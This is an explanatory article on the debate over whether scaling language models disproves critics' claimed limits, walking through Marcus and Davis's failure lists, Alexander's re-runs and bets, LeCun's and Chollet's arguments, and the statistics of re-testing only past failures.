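# Do larger language models keep disproving claims about what they cannot do?

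## What is being claimed, and by whom

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Since early LLMs drew public attention around 2019, critics have collected questions that the models get wrong, often ones a child could answer. Some critics have argued that these errors point to limits that no increase in size will remove. Later models have answered many of the same questions correctly. Some people see this history as a good reason to doubt the next claimed limit. Others reply that fixing particular errors doesn't address their argument, because the underlying weakness remains and keeps producing new ones.

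Those models differed in more than size, so the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of how an LLM is made.

### How an LLM comes about

The core of the training is a stage called pretraining, in which the network learns to guess missing words. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and is also a prominent critic of LLMs, described the process in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. Engineers blank out a word, as in "the cat is chasing the ___ in the kitchen", and the network gives every word in its dictionary a score, perhaps 100,000 scores in total, which a formula turns into probabilities. "Mouse" should get a high one. The training program compares the guess with the actual word and adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the right word scores a little higher next time. In the GPT models,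 which most of the early dispute was about, the missing word is always the next one. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers, so the method can use a large part of the internet.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering questions well. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes the usual methods of training it further, called post-training: experts write good answers for the model to imitate, or people rate its outputs and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rated outputs more likely. If the output is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so the model can practice at length without a human judge. This kind of practice produced reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.

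Those steps use computing power when the model runs, called inference compute. A developer can increase it without changing the parameters, either by letting the model write longer chains of steps or by having it produce many answers and using a second network to pick the best. Many systems can also call tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator or a search engine.

Scale covers a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, as well as the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters. Its successor GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion, roughly 117 times as many, or a little over two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In this debate, "orders of magnitude" usually refers to training compute, which grows roughly as parameters times data, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text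 require about a hundred times the compute.

When a new model does what an old one could not, the reason may be scale or some other difference between them. "Scale fixed it" is therefore a stronger claim than "a later model fixed it", but people on both sides use the two interchangeably.

### How strong is the claim?

A limit claim is a statement that LLMs, or some class of them, cannot do a given task. The claim can be that a particular model gets a particular question wrong, that scaling up the same kind of model and its data won't fix the error, or that no model of this kind could succeed even in principle, because of what it is. People often cite the same failure as evidence for all three.

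For example, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of LLMs, wrote about multiplication in *"Math is hard" — if you are an LLM* (2023). He began with individual models, discussing an experiment with MathGLM, which was trained on 50 million arithmetic records. On five-digit multiplication, ChatGPT got 5.43% of the problems right and the largest MathGLM, with 2 billion parameters, got 85.16%, while a pocket calculator gets them all right. MathGLM's accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. The essay's subtitle makes a claim about scaling, that LLMs don't truly understand multiplication "no matter how much data you train them on". In the body, Marcus wrote that such a model "never, ever" arrives at a complete and reliable representation of what multiplication is, which reads as a claim in principle.

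The numbers support these claims very unevenly. They settle the claim about ChatGPT as it stood in 2023. On scaling, a version of MathGLM with 500 million parameters had scored 83.45%, and quadrupling the parameters added less than two percentage points. That is some evidence, but a factor of four is only a bit over half an order of magnitude, and both models are tiny next to GPT-3. The data give very little support to the claim in principle, which rests on the argument that a network that generalizes by similarity to its training examples will do well near those examples, do worse far from them, and never find the rule. Falling accuracy on longer numbers is consistent with that argument, but also with a network that has the rule and makes occasional errors, because longer problems have more steps where an error can occur.

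The argument is older than LLMs. Marcus recalls that in the early 1990s he and the psychologist Steven Pinker made nearly the same case about English verbs. They argued that children seem to learn irregular past tenses by similarity and the regular ending as an abstract rule, and that the neural networks of the day could not learn the rule.

His claim is also limited to "pure" LLMs, and he grants that some kind of hybrid may well work. An LLM that gets the right answer by using a calculator therefore doesn't disprove the claim. This makes the claim hard to test on most of the systems people now use, because they have tools.

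Some claims that models cannot do something in principle don't list specific failures. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery unless it takes part in a community of working scientists. Such communities invent new language for problems nobody foresaw and settle what counts as data. Collins allows that a computer can find things no human could, as long as it works in a closed space with clean data or fixed rules, so he would not count a new mathematical theorem as a counterexample. It is less clear what he would count, because one can always say afterwards that the space was closed.

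### Alexander's cycle

The best-known statement of the opposing view is a blog post from June 2022. Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, was defending a prediction about DALL-E, an image generator that mixed up the details of complicated requests. He expected a slightly better model to fix most of this. A reader who went by Vitor objected that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world and were the heart of the matter. Alexander answered with a pattern he thought he had seen several times already:

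1. A company releases a new AI that does amazing things.
2. Somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails badly at trivial tasks, and argues that these tasks need true intelligence while the AI only matches patterns.
3. Within months or a few years a bigger pattern-matcher does the tasks without trouble.
4. The objectors find slightly less trivial tasks that the bigger model fails, and say that these are the ones that need true intelligence.
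5. The whole thing repeats.

His main example was GPT-2. In January 2020 Marcus had given it the beginnings of simple sentences to complete. When one sentence put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. Marcus described GPT-2 as a huge experiment in the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience. He judged that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. When Alexander gave the trophy sentence to a later version of GPT-3, the model completed it with "three".

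Alexander acknowledged that he was arguing from a track record, calling himself a dumb pattern-matcher extrapolating from a few past cases. He also accepted that Marcus might be right that GPTs lack something essential, because a program can stop making a particular mistake without becoming intelligent. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, would greet you afresh if you typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation. Somebody could easily build an ELIZA 2.0 that doesn't, and a critic could still correctly say that it has nothing like human intelligence. But Alexander argued that the listed failures could not be evidence that GPTs lacked something essential, since the next model or two had corrected them without anybody supplying it.

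Others make the claim without this caution. In June 2024, Axios summarized a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). In the essay, he wrote that skeptics had claimed year after year that deep learning could not do various things and had been "quickly proven wrong". This turns a remark about certain lists into a general rule, and supporting that rule requires counting all the claims, including the ones that held up.

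### The reply: the kind of failure, not the example

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He gave much of the credit or blame for the failure lists to his collaborator Ernest Davis, a specialist in commonsense reasoning. He conceded that things had gotten better, and that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he wrote that what mattered was whether the "general phenomena" could be replicated, not whether models still failed on the specific strings he and Davis had tested. They had sorted GPT-3's failures into errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, errors in tracking objects and people, and non sequiturs. Marcus held that no model had solved any of these problems and that there had been "zero qualitative change".

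People had just discovered that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised GPT-3's scores on a couple of well-known benchmarks. As an example, Davis added the phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3's output was that somebody must bury the cow and a new cow must then be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

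Marcus and Davis argue that the models fail because they have no cognitive model of the world. In their view, larger models were trained on more examples of how people string words together, which improves pattern matching but does not produce comprehension. Marcus expected the next generation to make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and thought it might take three paragraphs rather than one to make a model fail, but he did not expect the failures to stop.

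This position is coherent, and it does answer Alexander. If the cause of the failures is still there, a critic should expect individual examples to be corrected. But a critic could defend the position indefinitely, because anyone who may choose the questions will always find some failures, in people too. We therefore learn little from a new one unless we know how many attempts it took to find. Marcus acknowledged that his own sample was small. OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access, they had run about 150 examples through a borrowed account, and he said such testing could yield at best "a pretty good hunch". Measuring the failure rate in each of the six areas over several generations of models would test the thesis much better than any single example.

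By November 2026 Marcus was making a different argument. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, Marcus (2026) called the result truly amazing in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He also stressed Alpöge's guidance and the role of proof-checking software, and doubted that any of it carries over to fields where answers are harder to check.

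### What it would mean to have a model of the world

LeCun gives the clearest definition of a world model, as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state. Such a model makes it possible to plan by searching for actions that lead to a chosen state. One of the questions GPT-3 got wrong shows what lacking a world model might look like. The prompt said that someone had dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday and had yet to pick them up, then asked where the clothes were. A system that kept track of the situation would place the clothes still at the dry cleaner's, because nothing had moved them. GPT-3 continued with "I have a lot of clothes", a sentence a person might well write next to another sentence about clothes.

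Alexander did not accept that a world model must be a separate part that somebody adds. In a later answer to Marcus, he suggested that people have world models only in a loose sense, as messy habits of thought that approximate formal models when they work well. On this view, the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds layers of abstraction to predict them better, until some of the layers amount to logic. An LLM could then develop the same way as it grows. He put some of the failure-list questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model. One child and a short list prove nothing about LLMs, but the question is fair, because it is hard to say that she doesn't have one and equally hard to say what she has that would show up in her answers. Alexander put his confidence in this account of world models at close to 50-50.

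Two philosophers of science, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, call a more technical version of his idea the compression hypothesis in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024). According to this hypothesis, a network cannot predict text it has never seen just by memorizing what it has seen. It has to find compact summaries of the regularities, and the most compact summary of a body of data is often a simulation of whatever produced the data. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, used this reasoning to argue that predicting the next token (a word or part of one) well enough means understanding the reality behind it.

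Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on the board game Othello, in which researchers found that a language model had built an internal representation of the board that causally affected its choice of moves. By contrast, *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, covers research in which even the best-performing LLMs formed no true model of the world and its rules, and so could fail unexpectedly on similar tasks. The Othello result does seem to rule out the critics' unqualified claim that predicting the next item can never yield a model of what lies behind the items. But Othello has only 64 squares and a few rules, and it is still disputed whether language models reliably form such representations of everyday situations.

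### Scale helps, but is it enough?

Many researchers accept that bigger models are better but deny that growth alone will lead to human-level intelligence. LeCun, the most outspoken of them, said in a talk quoted in *AMI not AGI?* that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". He also told Manyika that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

LeCun often supports his claim that text alone will never be enough with a calculation, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (November 2026). Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or somewhat under 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through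 the eyes as the largest models have through text. The arithmetic is right, but it compares only the volume of data. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what it received a second earlier, while text records what people have already observed.

His argument about prediction seems stronger. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the dictionary is finite. It cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video, and most details of the frame are unpredictable. So he thinks that cutting video into little squares and treating them like words, as many laboratories have tried, is a poor way to learn about the physical world. He thinks a system should instead predict abstract descriptions that leave out the unpredictable details.

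LeCun also argues that old failures disappear because developers post-train their models on the questions people commonly ask. Many less common questions always remain uncovered, he says, and a model that looked brilliant can look stupid on those. If he is right, step three of Alexander's cycle happens more because of this patching than because models get larger. Testing models on new questions of the same kind as the old ones would help distinguish the effect of patching from the effect of size.

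In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His examples of what is missing were robots that can do a task without training for it and cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He compared the cars with a teenager, who learns to drive in a few hours. An LLM's proof of a famous conjecture therefore does not contradict his view.

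François Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He devised the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from a few small colored grids. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, a model that does a task after training on many similar cases has shown skill, but its intelligence remains an open question. In his view, scaling up can always add skill, so a long record of completed tasks would not by itself convince him that a model is intelligent.

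### Two scaling hypotheses

The optimists also make more than one claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version holds that a model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls predictably as training compute grows. This is testable, since it would be false if the error stopped falling as compute grew. They also find it rather uninteresting on its own, because nobody spends billions just to predict the next word slightly better.

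The strong version, which is the one people care about, holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that it is not falsifiable as it stands, because its proponents do not say which abilities will appear or when. If a larger model still can't do something, proponents can always reply that the next one will. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to name the abilities and register their predictions before the experiment.

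The critics' lists of failures partly supply what is missing here. A list names a task, on a date, before the next model exists, so Alexander's claim that the next model or two will do it can turn out false. Marcus's thesis also needs questions and a pass mark set in advance. Without them, "this general kind of failure will persist" is about as hard to refute as "new abilities will emerge."

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise another difficulty for both camps. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is a large part of the reason for thinking that the tests measure some common ability. Nobody has established this for LLMs, whose history is nothing like ours. A child who can add trophies can almost certainly add cookies and will know where the dry cleaning is. In a model these abilities may be separate, so a model's answer, right or wrong, is weaker evidence of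 what else it can do than a child's would be.

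## Published lists of failures, re-run on later models

Marcus published his first list in January 2020, in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He began with prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and also matched Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai to the right languages. Marcus then tried five smaller places, which presumably appear less often in the training text, and GPT-2 got only the Spanish city of Figueres right. For the Greek island of Mykonos, it gave the language as Creole. Other prompts required counting or a simple inference. When the prompt called for the total number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, GPT-2 gave "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". When the prompt said that everybody in Springfield loved Susan and that Peter lived in Springfield, GPT-2 continued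 with "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight".

Marcus also noticed that GPT-2's answers changed between attempts. Three times he told it that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, and had it complete a sentence about the man's most likely language. The answers were Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". He took this as a sign that the model had no stable grasp of what the words meant, which seems fair. But the variation also complicates every later comparison, because a prompt that got a wrong answer once might have got a right one on another attempt.

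GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, came out a few months after the list. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an early attempt to put Marcus's questions to it. The tester set up a scene in which the user interviews the physicist Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers clearly and correctly. In this role, GPT-3 answered that a dropped anvil would crush your foot, that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle would kill you, and that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. For two plates with a cookie on each, it gave two cookies, but for three plates it gave eight. It then also wrote the interviewer's next line, which corrected the total to three. The original GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2 trained on more text, so scale is the most likely reason for the improvement, though the Hawking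 scene may have helped.

*My Bet* reports Alexander's June 2022 re-run, in Marcus's own wording, of nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, using the latest GPT-3. The model was right about the trophies, the cookies, the acid, Mykonos and Hamburg. It was wrong about some keys left in a pub, which it said were "in my purse", and about a broken water bottle, which it said still held a third of a liter after all the water had come out. Two answers were debatable: that an anvil would make your foot "bleed", and that somebody who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Alexander leaned towards accepting the Trenton answer, since Americans don't usually boast to each other of speaking English, and the model answered English when he asked for the person's most likely first language. He put the total at five to seven out of nine. He also tried a similar prompt of his own alongside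 each of Marcus's, to make sure that OpenAI had not just added Marcus's examples by hand.

### The list for GPT-3

In August 2020, Marcus and Davis published six failures of GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. One was the question about the dry cleaner. Another prompt described someone with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." To get a dining table through a doorway that was too narrow, it suggested sawing the door in half and removing the top. It also wrote that a lawyer with stained trousers went to court in a bathing suit and was escorted in by a bailiff, and that someone who had stirred lemonade with a cigarette went on to found the Cremation Association of North America.

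The remaining example came from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. Janet wants to buy Jack a top, Penny advises against it because he already has one, and the text breaks off as Penny says "He will". A person would finish with something like "make you take it back", but GPT-3 finished with "get a top".

According to Marcus and Davis, a hundred times more input data had helped "only a bit". The figures they give elsewhere are 40 gigabytes of text for GPT-2 and 450 for GPT-3, about eleven times as much. The number of parameters had grown more than a hundredfold. They also anticipated the defense that GPT-3 often gets these problems right if you reword them. They had themselves got the right answer to the grape juice problem by turning it into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Their objection was that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. This is a good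 reason not to rely on the model, but much weaker evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge, since a system with no information about grape juice would not do better when the question was clearer.

The six failures came from a larger experiment of 157 runs, all published in Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay carried out the runs, trying most prompts twice at different values of temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. At temperature zero the model always chooses the word with the highest probability, while at 0.7 it sometimes chooses a less probable one. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the answers as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, but called these totals "essentially meaningless".

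They firmly discouraged other researchers from using the collection to measure progress, and they had good reasons. They had designed the prompts to be hard, and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. If the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt and kept no record of it.

### Why re-testing only the failures misleads

Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 four and a half points out of six on the published failures. In its new answers, the diner takes the legs off the table, and the lemonade drinker finds that the ash has made the drink more bitter. The model got half a point for the lawyer, who still wears the bathing suit but now has to justify it to the court. It still failed the prompt about Jack's top, answering "He will like a bottom."

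Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that this method could detect only improvement. Alexander had tested nothing that the old model got right, so he would have missed any new mistakes. Another problem is that some of the old failures would have disappeared even if the model had not changed.

Suppose GPT-3 had a 45% chance of success on every prompt, roughly its rate in 2020. If you collected its failures and ran them again on the same model, each would still have a 45% chance of success, so about 45% of them would seem fixed. With six failed prompts, the model would get four or more right about a quarter of the time.

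Some prompts are harder than others, and the hard ones are overrepresented among the failures, so a second run of the same model corrects a smaller share of them than its average success rate. As an extreme example, if a model has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 prompts right and no chance on another 50, its average success rate is 45%. The first run produces about 55 failures, five of them on the easier prompts. A second run would correct four or five of those, or about 8% of all the failures. In general, if the chances of success have mean *m* and variance *v* across the prompts, the expected share of failures that the model gets right on a second run is *m* − *v*/(1 − *m*). This equals *m* when all the prompts are equally hard, and falls to zero when the model either always or never gets a given prompt right.

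The 2020 data give a rough estimate of how often a failed prompt would succeed on another try, because most prompts were run at both temperatures on the same model. For 22 of the 67 outright failures among those prompts (33%), the run at the other temperature succeeded. Changing the temperature isn't quite the same as repeating a run, since temperature zero did better overall, but the result suggests that about a third of the failures would have gone away on another try. At that rate, four or more successes out of six would happen by chance about one time in ten.

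Marcus and Davis kept only prompts that had produced an unreasonable answer in AI Dungeon during pre-testing, yet GPT-3 got 45% of the runs right. Luck probably explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it, because the game may have used a weaker version of the model.

Two of the six published prompts had in fact already come out right in 2020, at the setting that the magazine article did not quote:

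| Prompt GPT-3 failed in the 2020 article | Other setting, Marcus and Davis (2020) | *My Bet* (2022) | Davis and Marcus (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | wrong | right | flawed |
| Table too wide for the doorway | right | right | right |
| Lawyer's bathing suit | wrong | half credit | wrong |
| A top for Jack | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | not run | right | right |
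| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | right | right | right |

Of Alexander's four clear successes, only the grape juice and the dry cleaner's could be new abilities, and the 2022 model did not fully repeat the grape juice success on a second try. His result for GPT-2 is stronger. GPT-2 was right about 20.6% of the time on a small benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019. If that was also its chance on each of the nine prompts, an unchanged model would have got five or more right on a second attempt only about 2% of the time. This estimate is rough because the benchmark had different questions, but luck is a poor explanation for a change that large.

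### The full re-run

Davis and Marcus ran the whole set on the new model within days, after removing duplicates and correcting some typing errors. It got 40 of 80 prompts right (50%), compared with 71 of 157 (45%) two years earlier. They acknowledged that the new version rambled less and gave fewer bizarre answers, but they saw only a slight improvement on their strict scale, which counted any clear error of content as a failure.

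Five points is well within the range of chance. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 4.0 points for the 2020 figure and 5.6 for the 2022 one. For the difference between them it is √(4.0² + 5.6²), or about seven points. Two equally good models would show a gap of five points or more, in one direction or the other, about half the time. (The formula treats all the runs as independent, which they weren't, because the same prompts recur, but no reasonable correction would turn five points into a clear gain.)

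Some answers had gotten worse. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that a log with six frogs has seven after two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five. A longer prompt included directions to a bridge and a warning that anyone who reached the big Masonic lodge in Gloucester had gone too far. The walker daydreams, then looks up to find the lodge in front of her. At both settings, the 2020 model's answer was that she had gone too far, which Marcus and Davis had called one of its more impressive successes. The 2022 model's answer was that she should continue north.

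Such reversals were not very common, though. Of the 18 prompts that the old model had gotten right at both settings, the new one got 15 right, two flawed and only the bridge wrong. At the other end were 19 prompts that the old model had failed at both settings and that ran again in essentially the same words. The new model solved four of these. One was a story in which Alexander points out a cat to Chloe, after which the old model had claimed that Chloe didn't know he had seen it. Davis (2022), in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, mentions about ten further runs with this story, all correct, so the model really does seem to have improved on it. (He left those runs out of his published collection, which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure".)

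Four out of 19 is a much smaller share than Alexander's four and a half out of six. It is probably a better guide to how many of the stubborn failures had disappeared, although a couple of those four may also be luck.

Davis and Marcus ran the 2022 tests only at temperature 0.7, but the 2020 total combines 48 successes out of 82 at temperature zero (59%) with 23 out of 75 at 0.7 (31%). They don't discuss this difference. At 0.7, the success rate rose from 31% to 50%, a gain of about two and a half standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as noise. The comparison isn't perfect, because Summers-Stay had also changed two other settings and a few prompts had run only at zero. But the gain fits Davis and Marcus's observation that the new model's answers varied much less, so the improvement may have been mostly in consistency. The old model at temperature zero still did slightly better than the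 new one at 0.7. Running the new model at temperature zero would have shown whether it had improved in any other way.

### Was the 2022 model bigger?

Alexander called the later model the "shiny new bigger version of GPT-3", and in the title of his post he credited AI size with solving the flubs. Davis and Marcus identified the model they used as text-davinci-002. There is no good evidence that it was bigger than the original GPT-3, davinci, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not announce a larger number for text-davinci-002, and outside catalogs also list its base model at 175 billion, with a question mark.

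OpenAI later explained that text-davinci-002 was built on a different model, code-davinci-002, which belonged to a series pretrained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI then post-trained it on responses written by people and on sample outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. So between 2020 and 2022 both the pretraining data and the post-training changed, while the size probably stayed the same. Few users knew this at the time. Alexander's second comparison therefore can't support the claim that size solves such errors, and his first, which started from GPT-2, combines a huge increase in size with the later changes.

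Some people suspected that OpenAI was correcting GPT-3's answers to particular questions. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes tests by the economist Gary Smith, who in January 2022 asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. He got two versions of yes, one no, and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" In March he asked twice more and got the same sensible warning both times. The answers to two of the Marcus and Davis prompts had also improved. Some other questions got evasive answers one day and direct ones the next. The first reply to "Should I start a campfire with a match or a bat?" was that there was no definitive answer, and a day later the reply was a match. When Smith asked instead whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire, the reply was evasive again.

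Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to write and grade responses, and he concluded that they were correcting the model's mistakes by hand overnight. OpenAI denied hiring anyone to edit generated answers, and Smith withdrew the claim. One reader asked the model the campfire question several times in a row. Most of the answers were fine, but one was that you can use either a match or a bat. The overnight improvements Smith saw probably came from the same chance variation between answers that affects the other re-runs, along with an update that OpenAI hadn't announced. The contractors did shape the model, but through training examples meant to improve its answers in general.

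### GPT-4

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a LessWrong user gave it Alexander's 15 prompts, nine from the GPT-2 list and six from the GPT-3 list. The user added only an instruction to complete each prompt in 50 words or less. GPT-4 got all 15 right, including the prompts about the lawyer and Jack's top.

The selection effect cannot explain GPT-4's perfect score, because even a model with a 70% chance on each prompt would get one only about once in 200 attempts. GPT-4 may have seen the answers, since the prompts had been on the internet for years and the magazine article explained that you should tip the table on its side or take off its legs. Readers raised this objection at once, and one of them reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is reassuring, but proper tests for contamination (test questions in the training data) use new problems,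 and many more of them. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so we can't tell from this result what role size played.

Marcus acknowledged that GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3 but pointed to other failures, such as its trouble with the word "third". When asked for the third letter of the third word in "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence", GPT-4 took the third word to be "third" instead of "the". Yet it could find the third item in a list. The trouble may partly be that the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

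In a January 2022 conversation with Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He believed that no text explains this, because everybody knows it already. Aschenbrenner, in his 2024 essay, counted this among the refuted predictions because GPT-4 easily handled such questions. This case is more informative than most of the Marcus and Davis examples because LeCun gave a specific reason for the expected failure. A correct answer suggests that models can piece the missing information together from what people do write, for instance about spilled drinks and moving vans. One should vary the objects before drawing that conclusion, because LeCun's remark put the original example into text. He could also still maintain that answering a question about a table is very different from predicting what a real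 one will do.

A few months after GPT-4's perfect score, Arkoudas (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* that the model had solved none of his 21 reasoning problems. He had made up most of them, and the rest were known puzzles that he altered so that the model would be less likely to recognize them. One of these was the Wason selection task, in which one has to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. He also examined GPT-4's explanations, because a model can reach a correct answer for bad reasons, and questioned it further about its mistakes. He considered the mistakes more than slips, and argued that a person who made them repeatedly under questioning would lack basic concepts such as logical entailment (one statement following necessarily from others).

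Arkoudas's conclusion was harsh but limited to GPT-4. He also considered a general argument, that no algorithm can settle every question in first-order logic (the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some") and that many easier kinds of reasoning take impractically long in the worst case. But he pointed out that people can't overcome these limits either, and that existing programs solve many such problems well enough in practice. He thought it implausible that an LLM would come to reason like a well-trained engineer, but he held that the question had to be decided by testing one system at a time.

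In the same year, GPT-4 scored 15 out of 15 on problems that older models had failed and zero out of 21 on new problems from Arkoudas, a skeptic who knew the model. The difference mainly shows how much scores depend on the choice of questions. Arkoudas tested only GPT-4, so his result doesn't show how later models would do on the same problems.

### Marcus's tables and o1

By early 2025 the questions looked more like office work. Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of all the US states with their population, area and median household income, sorted by income. It left out several states. He then asked it to add population density, and to count the vowels in each name in a similar table of Canadian provinces. He found more mistakes and called the excitement about human-level AI an example of the madness of crowds.

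In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd tried o1, an OpenAI reasoning model included in his $20-a-month subscription. It listed all 50 states, and the density column seemed fine. He then asked for the vowels in the names of those states, instead of starting again with the provinces, and this worked too. He expected the data still contained some errors, as a human assistant's would, but the ones Marcus had complained about did not appear.

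This was a quick check by one person who did not repeat the runs, and with only one attempt on each side, the selection effect applies here too. Unlike the later models in the earlier re-runs, o1 was already on sale when Marcus ran his test. His examples showed what a user of the free product could expect, which was reasonable to criticize, but they could not show the state of the technology as a whole. Todd attributed the better answers to o1's ability to double-check its work, which came from additional reinforcement learning on top of an ordinary LLM. If he was right, post-training and inference compute removed these errors without a larger model.

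## Bets and dated forecasts

Anyone who re-runs a list of past failures picks the test after the new model is out, and usually grades it too. A bet with a deadline limits that freedom, because the two sides settle the questions and the pass mark before either knows the result. A dated forecast does much the same if it includes a number that somebody can check later. A bet also has a definite loser, which is rare in this dispute. However, a public bet publishes its questions, which could then end up in a model's training data, and winning a bet doesn't show why the model succeeded.

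### The image bet

Alexander's prediction about DALL-E led to a bet with Vitor, the reader who had objected to it. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath, DALL-E 2 drew most of the shapes and colors but arranged them wrongly. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the right relations to each other. Alexander expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". Vitor thought that truly solving this one was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI.

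Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms they agreed on in June 2022. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts:

1. in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
2. in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
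4. as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
5. as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would produce ten images for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images had every detail right. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

One success in ten tries is a lenient standard. If a model gets a prompt right with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so a model that fails 14 times out of 15 still has about an even chance of passing that prompt. Winning the bet therefore requires only a model that sometimes draws these scenes correctly, which most people would not call mastery.

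Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. He gave Google's Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. Imagen did not draw people, so the pictures used robots instead. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so by his scoring, a model that met the terms already existed when the two men made the bet.

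Many readers thought Alexander had graded too generously. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters to AI developers, had ten of its raters judge each image. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because it was unclear whether a globe near the llama's rear end was a bell. None thought that any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. The company also had raters guess the prompts from the pictures alone, which is a useful check because people tend to see what they know a picture should contain. In the sample it published, one rater guessed that the llama's bell was around its neck, and another that it was hanging from the snout. Alexander accepted a score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

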